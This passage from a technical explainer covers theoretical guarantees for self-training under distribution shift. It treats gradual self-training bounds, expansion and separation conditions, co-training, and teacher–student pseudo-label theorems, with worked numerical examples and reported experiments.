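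3. Going back from pseudo-labels to true labels costs at most β again. The student's true loss is at most α⋆ + 2a/(1 − ρL). With n unlabelled inputs, there is a further term of order 1/√n.

Each step can thus multiply the loss by 2/(1 − ρL). After k steps, starting from a source loss α₀ ≥ α⋆, the bound has the form

e^{ck}(α₀ + O(1/√n)),

where c depends on ρL and has nothing to do with the expansion factor. If each shift covers half the margin, the factor is 4. With α⋆ = 0 and unlimited data, an initial loss of 1% gives limits of 4%, 16% and 64% after one, two and three steps, and none after four. If the initial loss is exactly zero, it stays zero.

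A sharper proof would not remove the exponential growth. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss after 2k steps is at least ½ · 2^k · α₀, until it reaches one half, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A batch of positive inputs drifts across the boundary and gets negative pseudo-labels. These wrong labels then hold the boundary in place while a larger batch crosses it.

The guarantee improves under stronger assumptions. If each class is a spherical Gaussian whose centre moves slowly, and the initial classifier is nearly optimal, a version of gradual self-training with unlimited data ends at the optimal classifier for the target. If the distribution does not move, the loss grows at most linearly, to (k + 1)α₀. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) finds that in linear regression, repeated rounds on the same domain first lower the total error and then raise it, because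 early rounds reduce random error while later ones accumulate systematic error.

### Evidence that the steps help

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on synthetic Gaussian data, on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and on American high school portraits classified by gender. The source portraits date from 1905 to 1935 and the target portraits from 1969 to 1973. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

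| Training | Gaussian data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training directly on the target | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The pooled runs used the same intermediate inputs without their order, so most of the gain on the digits came from the order. The gain on the portraits was smaller, and the final error of 16% was far above the source error of about 2%.

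Each step has to be small in how far individual examples move, not only in how much the proportions change. In another experiment, the intermediate domains contained only digits rotated by 0–5 degrees and by 55–60 degrees, and the second group's share rose by 5 percentage points at a time. Consecutive domains differed little in their proportions, but matching them still meant rotating some images by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5%, against 33.0% for direct self-training. The vehicle example from the beginning has the same structure, because slowly raising the share of motorcycles from 50% to 90% creates many intermediate domains without introducing any intermediate vehicles.

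Regularisation is also needed to make the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, because a copy of the teacher with larger weights is an optimal student if nothing limits the weights. Probabilistic pseudo-labels cause a similar problem, because the teacher already minimises the loss on them. In separate runs on the digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% without regularisation and to 44.1% with probabilistic labels. More data did not remove the need for regularisation. With 20,000 images, the student reached 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without it. The ramp loss also matters for the theorem, because the more common hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few badly mislabelled inputs can dominate training. Kumar and colleagues give a case in which a student trained with hinge loss gets every target input wrong after two steps.

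### A bound that grows linearly

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication at each step by an addition. For k steps with n unlabelled inputs each, their bound is

target loss ≤ source loss + O(kΔ + k/√n) + Õ(1/√(nk)),

where Δ is the average W_p distance between consecutive domains, for any p ≥ 1, and Õ hides logarithms as well as constants. The distance here counts differences in labels as well as in inputs. The proof requires that the classifier's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, that the loss changes by at most some rate a per unit of its arguments, and that the class of models is not too complex. The error rate jumps from 0 to 1 and does not qualify as such a loss, but the ramp loss does and is never smaller than the error.

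The proof rests on a lemma that holds for every such classifier h and any two domains P and Q:

|loss_P(h) − loss_Q(h)| ≤ a√(L² + 1) · W_p(P, Q).

Applying this lemma once, directly to the source and the target, bounds the source classifier's target loss by its source loss plus a constant times W_p(S, T). By the triangle inequality, W_p(S, T) is at most kΔ. The source classifier therefore has a guarantee of the same form even without retraining, minus the sampling terms. The linear bound shows that gradual self-training does limited harm when the whole path is short, but it does not explain why retraining helps.

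In the four-point example, a and L are both 1 and the source and target are 4/3 apart, so the lemma's upper bound on the loss is 1.9, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The exponential bound is zero because the initial loss is zero. The exponential bound is therefore more useful when the initial loss is tiny and every step is shorter than the margin, while the linear bound suits a moderate initial loss and a short total distance.

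*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the linear bound to guide the choice of intermediate domains. The path length kΔ is smallest when these domains lie on a shortest path between source and target, called a Wasserstein geodesic. For a fixed path length, the bound also includes k/√n, which grows with the number of steps k, and 1/√(nk), which shrinks. Taken at face value, the sum of these two terms is smallest at k ≈ 0.63, less than one step. Any preference for several steps comes from the hidden constants and logarithms, so choosing the number of steps still requires an experiment.

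Since Δ involves labels, He et al. assume covariate shift in some feature space and measure distances between features only. Covariate shift alone does not justify this, as the example of alternating points on a line shows. The labels must also change slowly across the feature space, which is a form of separation.

### Leaving out uncertain inputs

Kumar and colleagues discarded the 10% of inputs with the least confident predictions at each step, although they found similar results without this filter. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes such a fixed cut as usual practice. Its method instead alternates between labelling a batch and updating the classifier, so that a better classifier labels the later batches.

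*Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) separates inputs with wrong labels from inputs the student never sees, which the bounds above do not. Its bound on the excess target risk has one term for coverage, which is the penalty for rejecting inputs, and another for the pseudo-label error on the accepted inputs. Further terms account for the domain shift, the sample size and the regularisation. A percentile cut, such as dropping the lowest tenth, sets the coverage directly and reduces the error among the inputs that remain.

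Under conditions described as mild, the sum of the coverage and pseudo-label terms grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This happens if, for instance, round j contributes in proportion to 1/j. The total is then 2.9 times the first round's contribution after ten rounds and 5.2 times after a hundred. This is much slower than exponential growth, but it requires the contributions to shrink from round to round. The pseudo-label term does not shrink if the filter keeps inputs that the classifier labels confidently but wrongly, as can happen under a shift.

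### Generated intermediate domains

If nobody collected data between the source and the target, a program can construct some. He et al. pair source and target samples in a feature space by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the lowest total transport cost. They then place intermediate points along the line between each pair. Two methods from 2026 use flows, which move points gradually from one distribution towards another.

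Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, use samples to learn a sequence of maps, without first estimating the target's density. Their bound is the sum of the source loss, the cost of transport and of label changes along the path, a statistical term, and the source loss of a reference classifier. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, accuracy rose from 36.8% for the source classifier to 51.0%, and on the portraits it rose from 71.2% to 86.4%.

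Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, start from real intermediate domains and train a network to predict the direction in which features move from each domain to the next. For a fixed classifier h, they bound the target loss by

loss_S(h) + L_ℓ Σ_i W₁(P_i, P_{i+1}) + λ,

where P_i is the distribution of features in domain i, L_ℓ limits how fast the loss changes with the features, and λ is the counterpart of the term of that name in the discrepancy bound, with the same need for target labels. Their method reached 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on the portraits.

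These accuracies are comparable only within each paper, because the data and features differ between papers. For gradual self-training, Chen and colleagues report 39.9% on digits rotated by 60 degrees, with four intermediate domains, and Huang and colleagues report 83.8% on their own rotated digits.

Generated domains also support an error bound less strongly than real ones. A program computes them from the source data and the target inputs, so they cannot rule out the possibility that the target labels are reversed. Chen and colleagues accordingly list as a limitation the assumption that labels stay the same along the path. Real intermediate inputs have no labels either, but they show whether the data passed through the region in between.

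### When to choose this route

The pairing bound is the first to try when the shift has a known cause that preserves the label and moves inputs by less than the radius within which most predictions are certifiably stable. Sensor noise and slight blur are typical cases. The bound is also easy to audit because everything in it except the pairing comes from labelled source data.

Gradual self-training makes sense when dated or otherwise ordered inputs are available and each batch differs from the last by less than the margin. Labeling a small sample from one intermediate domain is a useful precaution because it shows how much error has built up. If the error is too large, retraining the classifier on more labels from that domain can reduce it before the remaining steps.

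Neither approach suits a target whose groups are in different proportions than in the source, or one with new groups that can't be reached from the source in small steps. In those cases, the guarantee has to come from how the inputs within each class connect to one another.

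## Checking that classes are separate and hang together

Separation and expansion need exact definitions before anyone can check them.

Let P be the distribution of the unlabelled inputs, for instance an even mix of source and target. Let P_i(V) be the share of class i that lies in a set V, and let N(V) be the set of inputs that neighbour at least one member of V. Every input is its own neighbour, so N(V) contains V.

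Separation with parameter μ means that R(g⋆) < μ, so the true label stays the same throughout the transformation set B(x) for all but a small share μ of inputs. If each B(x) is a ball of radius ρ and the classes lie more than 2ρ apart, μ can be as small as we like, because every point within ρ of a class can take that class's label.

Expansion comes in two versions. In the multiplicative version of Wei and colleagues, class i satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a has

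P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1}, with c > 1.

With a = 1/2 and c = 1.5, for example, any tenth of the class has neighbours that make up at least 15% of the class. The condition covers every set, however small or oddly shaped, so a handful of photographs with no neighbours outside the group is enough to violate it.

Constant expansion is more forgiving. It has two parameters, q and ξ, and concerns only sets V that have probability at least q and take up at most half of each class. For these it requires

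P(N⋆(V) \ V) ≥ min{ξ, P(V)},

where N⋆(V) contains only neighbours of the same class and "\ V" removes V itself. Isolated groups with a total probability below q no longer matter. Multiplicative expansion with a = 1/2 implies constant expansion for any ξ, with q = ξ/(c − 1).

### Where expansion comes from

The condition grew out of co-training, a method for inputs that have two descriptions, or views. A web page, for example, has the words on the page and the links that point to it. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) proposed training one classifier on each view and using each classifier's predictions as labels for the other. For their analysis, they assumed that either view alone determines the label and that the two views are independent within each class.

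Independence makes the student's error easy to recover. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher sees only the first view and mislabels a share α of a class, and the student sees only the second view and mislabels a share e. Their mistakes are independent, so they disagree on a share

e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α = α + e(1 − 2α)

of the class. If α = 20% and they disagree on 23%, the student's error is 3%/0.6 = 5%. The student cannot share the teacher's mistakes more often than chance allows.

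Lang and colleagues show that this is a special case of learning with neighbourhoods. If two inputs count as neighbours when their second views are identical, a student given only the second view always makes the same prediction for neighbours, so it is perfectly stable.

In real data, the two views are rarely independent. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition, expansion. Roughly, it requires that inputs on which only one view's classifier is confident remain common enough for that classifier to keep supplying new labels to train the other. They proved that expansion is sufficient for co-training to succeed, given strong enough learning algorithms, and to some extent necessary. Expansion also explains why co-training runs in rounds, since the labels spread a little further with each exchange, while a single exchange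 would be enough if the views were independent.

Wei and colleagues treat an input and one of its neighbours as the two views. These views are strongly correlated, so the independence argument does not apply, but an expansion argument does. They point out that the 2004 analysis needs every confident pseudo-label to be correct. Their analysis allows wrong ones and replaces the rounds with a single training objective that rewards stability.

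### Why stability forces a wrong region to be small

The central argument concerns the edge of a wrongly labelled region. For a classifier g and a class i, let U be the set of stable inputs of class i that g mislabels. The edge of U is the set of inputs of class i that neighbour U but are not in it.

1. Let x be an input on the edge, with a neighbour x′ in U. If x were stable, the two would receive the same label, as stable neighbours always do. Then g would mislabel x too, and x would belong to U. Since it does not, x is unstable.
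2. The whole edge therefore consists of unstable inputs. Its share of class i is at most R_i(g), the instability of g within the class.
3. Suppose U makes up at most half of the class. By (1/2, c)-expansion, the edge has a share of at least min{(c − 1)P_i(U), 1 − P_i(U)}. Because 1 − P_i(U) is at least P_i(U), this is no less than min{c − 1, 1} · P_i(U).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give P_i(U) ≤ max{1/(c − 1), 1} · R_i(g).
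5. The remaining mistakes in the class are unstable inputs, which add at most R_i(g).

Averaging over the classes gives

err(g) ≤ max{c/(c − 1), 2} · R(g).

The multiplier is 3 when c = 1.5 and 11 when c = 1.1. It stays at 2 for all c ≥ 2, so expansion beyond that point does not improve this bound.

Separation, which the proof does not use, ensures that an accurate classifier can be stable. If many vehicles had persons as neighbours, any classifier that told them apart would change its prediction around many inputs, and R(g) would be large.

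The bound needs the assumption in step 3 that g is stably wrong on at most half of each class. Without it, the bound would also cover a classifier that answers "person" for every input. The later theorems use a teacher to rule such classifiers out. Wei and colleagues also prove a version that needs no labeled data, in which the classifier must predict every class often enough.

### A guarantee up to the names of the classes

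Without labels, nobody can tell which cluster of inputs is called "vehicle". The error in this version is therefore the smallest error that g can have after a renaming of its predicted classes. Let p_min be the probability of the smallest true class. Theorem 3.6 of Wei and colleagues assumes (1/2, c)-expansion, separation with parameter μ, and

p_min > max{2/(c − 1), 2} · μ.

Among all classifiers that predict every label with probability greater than max{2/(c − 1), 2} · R(g), let ĝ be one with the lowest instability. Then, up to renaming,

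err(ĝ) ≤ max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ.

With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.5%, the error is at most 1.5%, provided that every class has a probability above 2%.

The proof first matches predicted classes to true ones. Suppose some predicted class held at most half of the stable inputs of every true class. Its stable inputs would then have an edge made of unstable inputs, as before. But the predicted class is so large that expansion would make this edge larger than R(g), which is impossible. So every predicted class holds the majority of the stable inputs of some true class. Two predicted classes can't hold a majority of the same true class's stable inputs, and there are as many predicted classes as true ones, so they match one to one. After renaming, g is stably wrong on at most half of each class, and the edge argument bounds its error. The true labelling g⋆ is among the permitted classifiers and has instability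 below μ, so the most stable permitted classifier does too.

An intermediate result is more useful for judging a particular classifier. Any classifier g that predicts every label often enough, even if it isn't the most stable one, has an error of at most max{c/(c − 1), 2} · R(g) after its labels are renamed. This replaces μ, which depends on unknown labels, with R(g), which certification can bound from above, though the factor c is still an assumption.

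Labelled source data can show which class each of g's labels refers to. Let P be an even mix of source and target, and let ε be the limit on g's error after renaming. If the matching gave the label "vehicle" to another class, every vehicle that g calls "vehicle" would count as an error after renaming, so these vehicles could have a total probability of at most ε under P. If the source vehicles among them already exceed that limit, the label must refer to vehicles. With ε = 1.5%, they need to make up more than 3% of the source, because the source is half of the mix. Once every label has been confirmed, the target error is at most 2ε = 3%, because the target is the other half. This works only if expansion holds for the mix, which requires each class to hang together across the two domains.

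### An interval with and without a gap

An example with a single class on a line shows what the conditions exclude. Let the class be uniform on [0, 1], with the source on the left half and the target on the right half, and let ρ = 0.05. Two inputs are then neighbours if they are at most 0.1 apart.

Suppose a classifier labels inputs correctly to the left of a cut and incorrectly to the right. If the cut is at least 0.05 from both ends, the unstable inputs are those within 0.05 of it, and they make up 10% of the class. The edge argument gives the same figure. With a cut at 0.5, the stable misclassified inputs run from 0.55 to 1 and their neighbours extend down to 0.45, so the edge between 0.45 and 0.55 contains exactly the unstable inputs.

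A cut near an end of the interval makes less of the class unstable, but any change of prediction inside the interval makes at least 5% of the class unstable. A classifier with instability below 5% must therefore give the whole class one label. If that label is right on the source half, it is right on the target half as well.

The general bounds are looser than this direct argument. The sets that expand least are intervals at one end. The half from 0 to 0.5 has neighbours up to 0.6, so c = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the multiplier is 6. If instability is 4%, the multiplicative bound limits the error to 24%. Constant expansion gives a tighter bound here because the neighbours outside any set that covers at most half of the interval cover at least 0.1. When R(g) is below 10%, the stable wrong part is at most R(g), so the limit is 2 × 4% = 8%. The true error is zero if the classifier is right anywhere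 in the class.

If we move the target half to the right, so that it runs from 0.62 to 1.12, it leaves a gap of 0.12. A classifier can then change its prediction at 0.56, which is more than 0.05 from every input. This classifier is perfectly stable, right on the whole source and wrong on the whole target. A classifier that is right on both halves would have the same source error and the same instability, so these two quantities cannot distinguish them. Expansion rightly fails here because the target half has no neighbours outside itself, which gives c = 1.

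The guarantee weakens before the gap reaches 2ρ. With a gap of 0.06, c is 1.08 and the multiplier is 13.5. A classifier can then be wrong on the whole target with an instability of only 4%, which gives a limit of 13.5 × 4% = 54%. The actual error on the mix is 50%, so the limit holds, but it is useless as a guarantee for the target.

### Examples in many dimensions

Wei and colleagues show that small neighbourhoods can connect a class even in high-dimensional spaces, where each neighbourhood contains almost none of the data. Their first example is a mixture in which each class is a d-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d in every direction. They take B(x) to be a ball of radius 1/(2√d) and show that each class satisfies expansion with a = 1/2 and c = 1.5.

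For d = 10,000 the radius is 0.005, so neighbours can be at most 0.01 apart. A typical input is about 1 from the centre of its class, and two random inputs of the same class are about 1.41 apart, about 140 times the maximum distance between neighbours.

Expansion still holds because 0.01 is also one standard deviation along any single direction. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among sets of the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) gains the least from adding its neighbours. Adding the neighbours of a half-space with probability 0.5 moves the cut by one standard deviation and raises the probability to 0.84, a factor of 1.68. Half-spaces with lower probability grow by a larger factor.

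The classes can also be close together. For μ to fall below an inverse power of d, their centres need to be only a constant multiple of √(log d)/√d apart. Suppose two equally common classes in 10,000 dimensions have centres 0.06 apart. The boundary is then three standard deviations from each centre, and μ is about 0.6%. With c = 1.5, the theorem limits the error to about 1.8%. Yet two inputs from different classes are typically only 0.001 farther apart than two from the same class, so grouping a sample by distance would not find the classes.

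The second example allows curved classes. A generator Q_i turns a Gaussian vector z, with d coordinates and standard deviation 1/√d, into an input with more coordinates. The generator may stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most κ. Two vectors at most 1/√d apart therefore produce inputs at most κ/√d apart, and these inputs are neighbours when the balls have radius κ/(2√d). The class then expands at least as much as the Gaussian did, so c is again 1.5.

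Here d is the number of ways in which members of the class vary, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels. The radius stays small compared with the inputs if κ is much smaller than d^{1/4}, which is 10 when d = 10,000. For that d, the radius is 0.01 at κ = 2 and inputs have a typical size of at least about 0.5, but at κ = 10 the radius is 0.05 and the typical size may be only 0.1.

In both examples, each class is connected by construction, because a Gaussian has no gaps and a generator that stretches distances by a limited factor cannot create any. The examples prove that expansion is compatible with high dimension and small neighbourhoods, but they are not evidence that cars and motorcycles, or photographs from two countries, form one connected class. The manifold example also has to assume separation, since nothing in it keeps the curved classes apart.

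### The price of a larger neighbourhood

A larger radius can raise both c and μ. In the two-class Gaussian example, increasing the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 raises c from 1.68 to 1.95 and μ from 0.6% to 2.3%. The error bound rises from 1.5% to 4.7%, so the larger radius is the worse choice there.

When a class has gaps, only an intermediate radius may work. Suppose the two halves of a class on a line are 0.06 apart and the next class is 0.2 away. A radius below 0.03 leaves the halves unconnected, and one above 0.1 makes members of different classes neighbours. Any radius in between connects the class and keeps it separate from the next. If the gap inside the class were 0.3, no radius would do both, because any radius large enough to bridge the gap would also join the two classes.

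The same happens with augmentations. Light cropping leaves most of a motorcycle in the picture, but very heavy cropping can reduce a picture of a motorcycle and a picture of a pedestrian to the same patch of road. The patch can have only one true label, so at least one of the two pictures is unstable under the true labelling and counts towards μ. In a blog post on this theory, the Stanford AI Lab credits much of the success of recent self-training methods to strong augmentation, which it says increases c, but warns that augmentation that is too strong can break separation.

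The post also acknowledges that a large class may consist of subclasses with few connections between them, so expansion may fail for the class as a whole. One remedy is to require expansion only within each component, as in the theorem for teachers that are reliable only on the source.

### Can anyone check these conditions?

People can partly test separation by generating one random neighbour for each of 300 target inputs and judging whether the label has changed. If it has not changed in any of the 300 pairs, the share of random neighbours with a different label is below 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. This supports only average-case separation, whereas μ in the theorem is a worst-case measure.

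Expansion is harder to test because it is a property of the whole distribution and usually fails on a sample. In the interval example, 1,000 random inputs would almost certainly form a connected chain. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 dimensions, however, each sampled input's only neighbour is itself, so c = 1 for the sample even though c is at least 1.5 for the population. Methods that pass labels between sampled neighbours would need a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the dimension. A trained network avoids this requirement if its predictions are also stable on inputs outside the training set.

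Even with the full list of inputs and neighbours, checking every subset is infeasible, because a list of just 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ subsets. Lang and colleagues note that testing exactly whether all subsets expand is coNP-complete. It is quick to verify that a given set fails to expand, but no known method can efficiently confirm that no such set exists.

#### Searching among generated images

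Wei and colleagues made up for the shortage of sampled neighbours by using BigGAN, a network that generates images from random codes. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten broad classes, such as dogs, cars and boats, and it reached 93.74% accuracy. For each of 200 further images per class, they then adjusted the code step by step to find an image that looked nearly the same but was misclassified.

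For 20% of the images, the search found a misclassified image within a distance of 19.8, which the paper describes as an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The misclassified set has a probability of 6.3%, so adding its neighbours multiplied its probability by at least 3.2. The closest images in a sample of 100,000 were much farther away, which illustrates the difference between the population and a sample.

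A student trained for stability on the classifier's pseudo-labels reached 95.69% accuracy. It also corrected 67% of the misclassified images that the search had found at a distance of more than 1 from their starting image, and it corrected images more often the closer they were to that starting image. This fits the edge argument, in which correctly labelled neighbours override wrong labels.

The experiment is a weak measurement of c. Expansion requires every small set to grow, and the search examined only one. Some subsets of that set might hardly grow. Generated images may also be better connected than photographs, because the generator turns a continuous range of codes into images.

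#### Testing only the sets that matter

The edge argument uses expansion for only one set, the classifier's stable mistakes. Lang and colleagues therefore require expansion only for sets that could be the stable mistakes of some classifier in the student's model class. For linear classifiers, there are far fewer such sets than possible subsets.

They also measure expansion between two different sets A and B, such as inputs with wrong and with correct pseudo-labels. For a set U inside B, the expansion is

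c(U) = P(N(U) | A) / P(U | B),

and c is the smallest such ratio among the permitted sets with P(U | B) above a threshold q. Because A and B do not overlap, U no longer counts among its own neighbours, so a value below 1 can still be useful.

The denominator is easy to estimate from a sample of B. For the numerator, Lang and colleagues use a neighbour oracle, any procedure that takes an input x from A and returns one of its neighbours n(x) in B. In their experiment, they used language models as the oracle to paraphrase film reviews. If n(x) lies in U, then x is a neighbour of U, so the share of inputs in A with n(x) in U cannot exceed the true numerator. Suppose a classifier makes stable mistakes on 100 of 1,000 inputs sampled from B, and that for 80 of 1,000 inputs sampled from A, the oracle returns a neighbour on which the classifier makes a stable mistake. The estimated ratio is then 8%/10%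 = 0.8.

A sampling theorem extends this from one set to the whole collection. With high probability, the estimate exceeds the ratio it approximates by at most order √(V/n) for every permitted set at once. Here n is the number of inputs sampled from A, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different sets the collection contains. The constants in this bound are large. For V = 3 (the value for straight-line classifiers on two features) and sets that make up at least a tenth of B, guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 takes more than 100 million inputs.

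Finding the worst set in the sample is still intractable, so Lang and colleagues use a heuristic. They retrain the classifier five times, each time on a random 80% of the training data, compute the ratio for each resulting set, and keep the smallest ratio. On film reviews, this gave values between 0.16 and 0.98, depending on the class and the pair of sets.

Such a value can be higher than the true c, because five similar classifiers can easily miss the worst set, so it is not a lower limit on c. The oracle can also make the estimate too low by missing neighbours. The procedure needs true labels to identify the mistakes, and Lang and colleagues also used a classifier trained on true labels to filter the paraphrases. Anyone with several hundred labelled target inputs could estimate the target error directly. The measurements are therefore best read as evidence that expansion occurs in real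 data of a similar kind, which is also the purpose Lang and colleagues give for them.

#### A test that can refute expansion

The edge argument also gives a test that needs no class labels, only the domain of each input, which is already known. The test trains a classifier h to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, with a penalty for instability. If h succeeds with little instability, the stable inputs it classifies as target have a small edge, because h is unstable on every input in that edge.

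In the interval with a gap of 0.06, such a classifier puts its cut in the gap. It stably labels 48% of the inputs "target" and is unstable on 4%. The neighbours of that 48% therefore make up at most 52% of the inputs, so c is at most 52/48, or about 1.08. With a gap of 0.12, h is stable on every input and the test shows that c = 1. The same calculation works with several classes, as long as the inputs stably labelled "target" make up at most half of each class.

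If R(h) is low, that is a reason to reject any claimed bound that relies on a c larger than R(h) between the two domains. A high R(h) is only weak evidence for such a bound, since a better-trained h might find a split with a lower R, and the class may have gaps somewhere other than between source and target.

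## When the teacher is already mostly right on the target

The edge argument limits a classifier's error only if the classifier is stably wrong on at most half of each class. A mostly correct teacher can ensure this, because a student that usually agrees with it cannot be wrong about most of a class. Wei and colleagues base a theorem about students trained on pseudo-labels on this idea. Source data enter the theorem only through the teacher, so every probability in this section is under the target distribution T.

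Let e = err_T(g_tc) be the teacher's target error and

D(g) = P_{x∼T}[g(x) ≠ g_tc(x)]

the share of target inputs on which a student g disagrees with the teacher.

### The conditions

Let a be the teacher's worst class error, the largest share of any class that it mislabels. Besides separation with parameter μ, the theorem requires two things:

- The teacher mislabels less than a third of every class, so a < 1/3.
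- Every set that makes up at most a share a of a class has neighbours with at least c₀ times its probability, where c₀ > 3.

The bounds use c = min{c₀, 1/a}, which caps c at 1/a because no set can grow beyond its whole class. If a is 10%, a set containing 10% of its class can grow at most tenfold, even if much smaller sets grow a hundredfold.

The teacher's error on its worst class matters more than its average error. The teacher in the vehicle example has a 27.2% error on target vehicles, so it meets the first condition, but c can be at most 3.7. If it mislabelled 40% of motorcycles instead of 30%, its error on vehicles would be 36.2% and the condition would fail. It would fail even if persons made up half of the target and the teacher labelled them all correctly, which would bring its total error down to 18.1%.

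This theorem requires a factor above 3, while the theorem for unlabelled data requires only c above 1. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the damage that wrong pseudo-labels could do to the student in the worst case. However, only sets up to the size of the teacher's mistakes have to expand here, rather than sets up to half of a class.

### The objective and the theorem

The student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and its instability:

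L(g) = (c + 1)/(c − 1) · D(g) + 2c/(c − 1) · R(g) − e.

The last term does not depend on g, so it can be ignored in training. A precise value of c is not needed either, because instability counts 2c/(c + 1) times as much as disagreement, and this ratio stays between 1.5 and 2 for every c above 3.

Lemma 4.2 of Wei and colleagues states that, for every classifier g,

err_T(g) ≤ L(g).

Theorem 4.3 follows by inserting the true labelling g⋆ into the objective. The true labelling disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, so D(g⋆) = e, and separation gives R(g⋆) < μ. A student ĝ that minimises L cannot have a higher value than g⋆. Therefore

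err_T(ĝ) ≤ L(ĝ) ≤ L(g⋆) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · e + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

The bound assumes that g⋆ is among the classifiers the student can represent and that training finds the minimum of its objective. If training ends δ above that minimum, the bound rises by δ.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of every class and μ is 1%. The table splits the limit into its two terms.

| c | Term from the teacher's error | Term from separation | Limit on the student's error |
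|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 9.1% | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 9.3% |
| 6 | 4.0% | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| 10 (the cap) | 2.2% | 2.2% | 4.4% |

At c = 3.2 the limit is higher than the teacher's own error, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The two are equal here at c = 3.75. In general, the limit is below e only if e(c − 3) > 2cμ. No value of c satisfies this when e is 2μ or less, so the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement on a teacher that is already nearly as good as the separation of the classes allows.

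### Why repeating a mistake costs more than it saves

Suppose the teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 target vehicles, c = 6, and a perfectly stable student mislabels exactly 10 of those 100. With their neighbours, these 10 make up at least 60 vehicles, and the student must mislabel all of them because it gives neighbours the same label. The 50 or more neighbours outside the original 10 must have correct pseudo-labels, because any vehicle that both classifiers mislabel is already among the 10. The student therefore contradicts at least 50 correct pseudo-labels and agrees with at most 10 wrong ones.

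In general, let V be the set of inputs that both classifiers mislabel. A perfectly stable student disagrees with the teacher on at least (c − 1)P(V) inputs that the teacher labels correctly. It also disagrees wherever it corrects the teacher, which adds e − P(V). Together,

D(g) ≥ e + (c − 2)P(V).

If the student fits the pseudo-labels at least as well as the true labelling does, D(g) is at most e, and P(V) must be zero. The student then corrects all of the teacher's mistakes. These corrections use up all the permitted disagreement, so the student adds no new mistakes and its error is zero. In their sketch of this case, Wei and colleagues count fewer of the neighbours as correctly labelled and get a weaker bound of 2e/(c − 1).

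A real student's predictions are somewhat unstable, which weakens the argument at the edge of V. Let w be the probability that both classifiers mislabel an input and o the probability that only the student does, so that err_T(g) = w + o. The general proof has three steps.

1. Where the teacher is right, the two disagree on exactly the share o. Where the teacher is wrong, they disagree at least where the student is right. Hence D(g) ≥ o + e − w.
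2. Let u be the probability of the unstable inputs that both mislabel. The stable ones have probability w − u, and their neighbours of the same class add at least (c − 1)(w − u). Each added neighbour is either unstable or an input that only the student mislabels, so (c − 1)(w − u) ≤ o + R(g). Since u is at most R(g), it follows that (c − 1)w ≤ o + c·R(g).
3. Multiplying the inequality from step 1 by c + 1 and the one from step 2 by 2, then adding them, gives

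(c + 1)D(g) + 2c·R(g) ≥ (c + 1)e + (c − 1)o + (c − 3)w.

Because w cannot exceed e, the right-hand side is at least (c − 1)(e + w + o). Dividing by c − 1 and subtracting e gives Lemma 4.2.

The inequality in step 3 also yields a bound that does not contain the teacher's error. For c above 3, its right-hand side is at least (c + 1)e + (c − 3)·err_T(g). For the trained student, the left-hand side is at most (c + 1)e + 2cμ, because that is the limit for the true labelling. The terms in e cancel, leaving

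err_T(ĝ) ≤ 2cμ/(c − 3).

In the example, the version without e gives a bound of 4% for c = 6 and 8% for c = 4, compared with 6.4% and 9.3% from the theorem. For c = 3.2 it gives 32%, so the theorem's 12% is the better bound. The version without e is lower exactly when the theorem guarantees an improvement over the teacher.

This version of the bound still depends on the teacher's error, because c cannot exceed 1/a. Even at maximum expansion, the bound is 2μ/(1 − 3a). With μ = 1%, it rises from 2.9% to 20% as the teacher's worst class error rises from 10% to 30%.

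### Training more than once

A student that improves on its teacher can become the next teacher. If the conditions hold in every round with the same c and μ, the theorem applies each time with a smaller e. For c = 6, the bounds on the student's error after one, two and three rounds are 6.4%, 5.0% and 4.4%, and they approach 4%. For c = 4, they fall from 9.3% towards 8%. These end points are again 2cμ/(c − 3), so by this calculation further rounds do not improve on the sharper bound for the first student. Further rounds could help if smaller sets expand more, since c may then rise as the teacher's mistakes become rarer.

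Cai and colleagues report that a revised version of Wei and colleagues' paper adds a refinement, based on iterative training, that reduces the dependence on the teacher's target error. They add that the refinement still requires a teacher that is mostly correct on the target and an expansion factor much larger than 1.

Each new teacher must also satisfy the condition on its worst class, which a limit on total error does not ensure. For example, a student with a total error of 4% could be wrong on 40% of a class that makes up a tenth of the target. That student would have a lower total error than its teacher but would not qualify as a teacher itself.

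### What can be computed without labels

Running both classifiers on unlabelled target inputs gives an estimate of D(g), and certification gives an upper estimate of R(g). The factor c remains an assumption. Lemma 4.2 also subtracts e, which nobody can measure without target labels.

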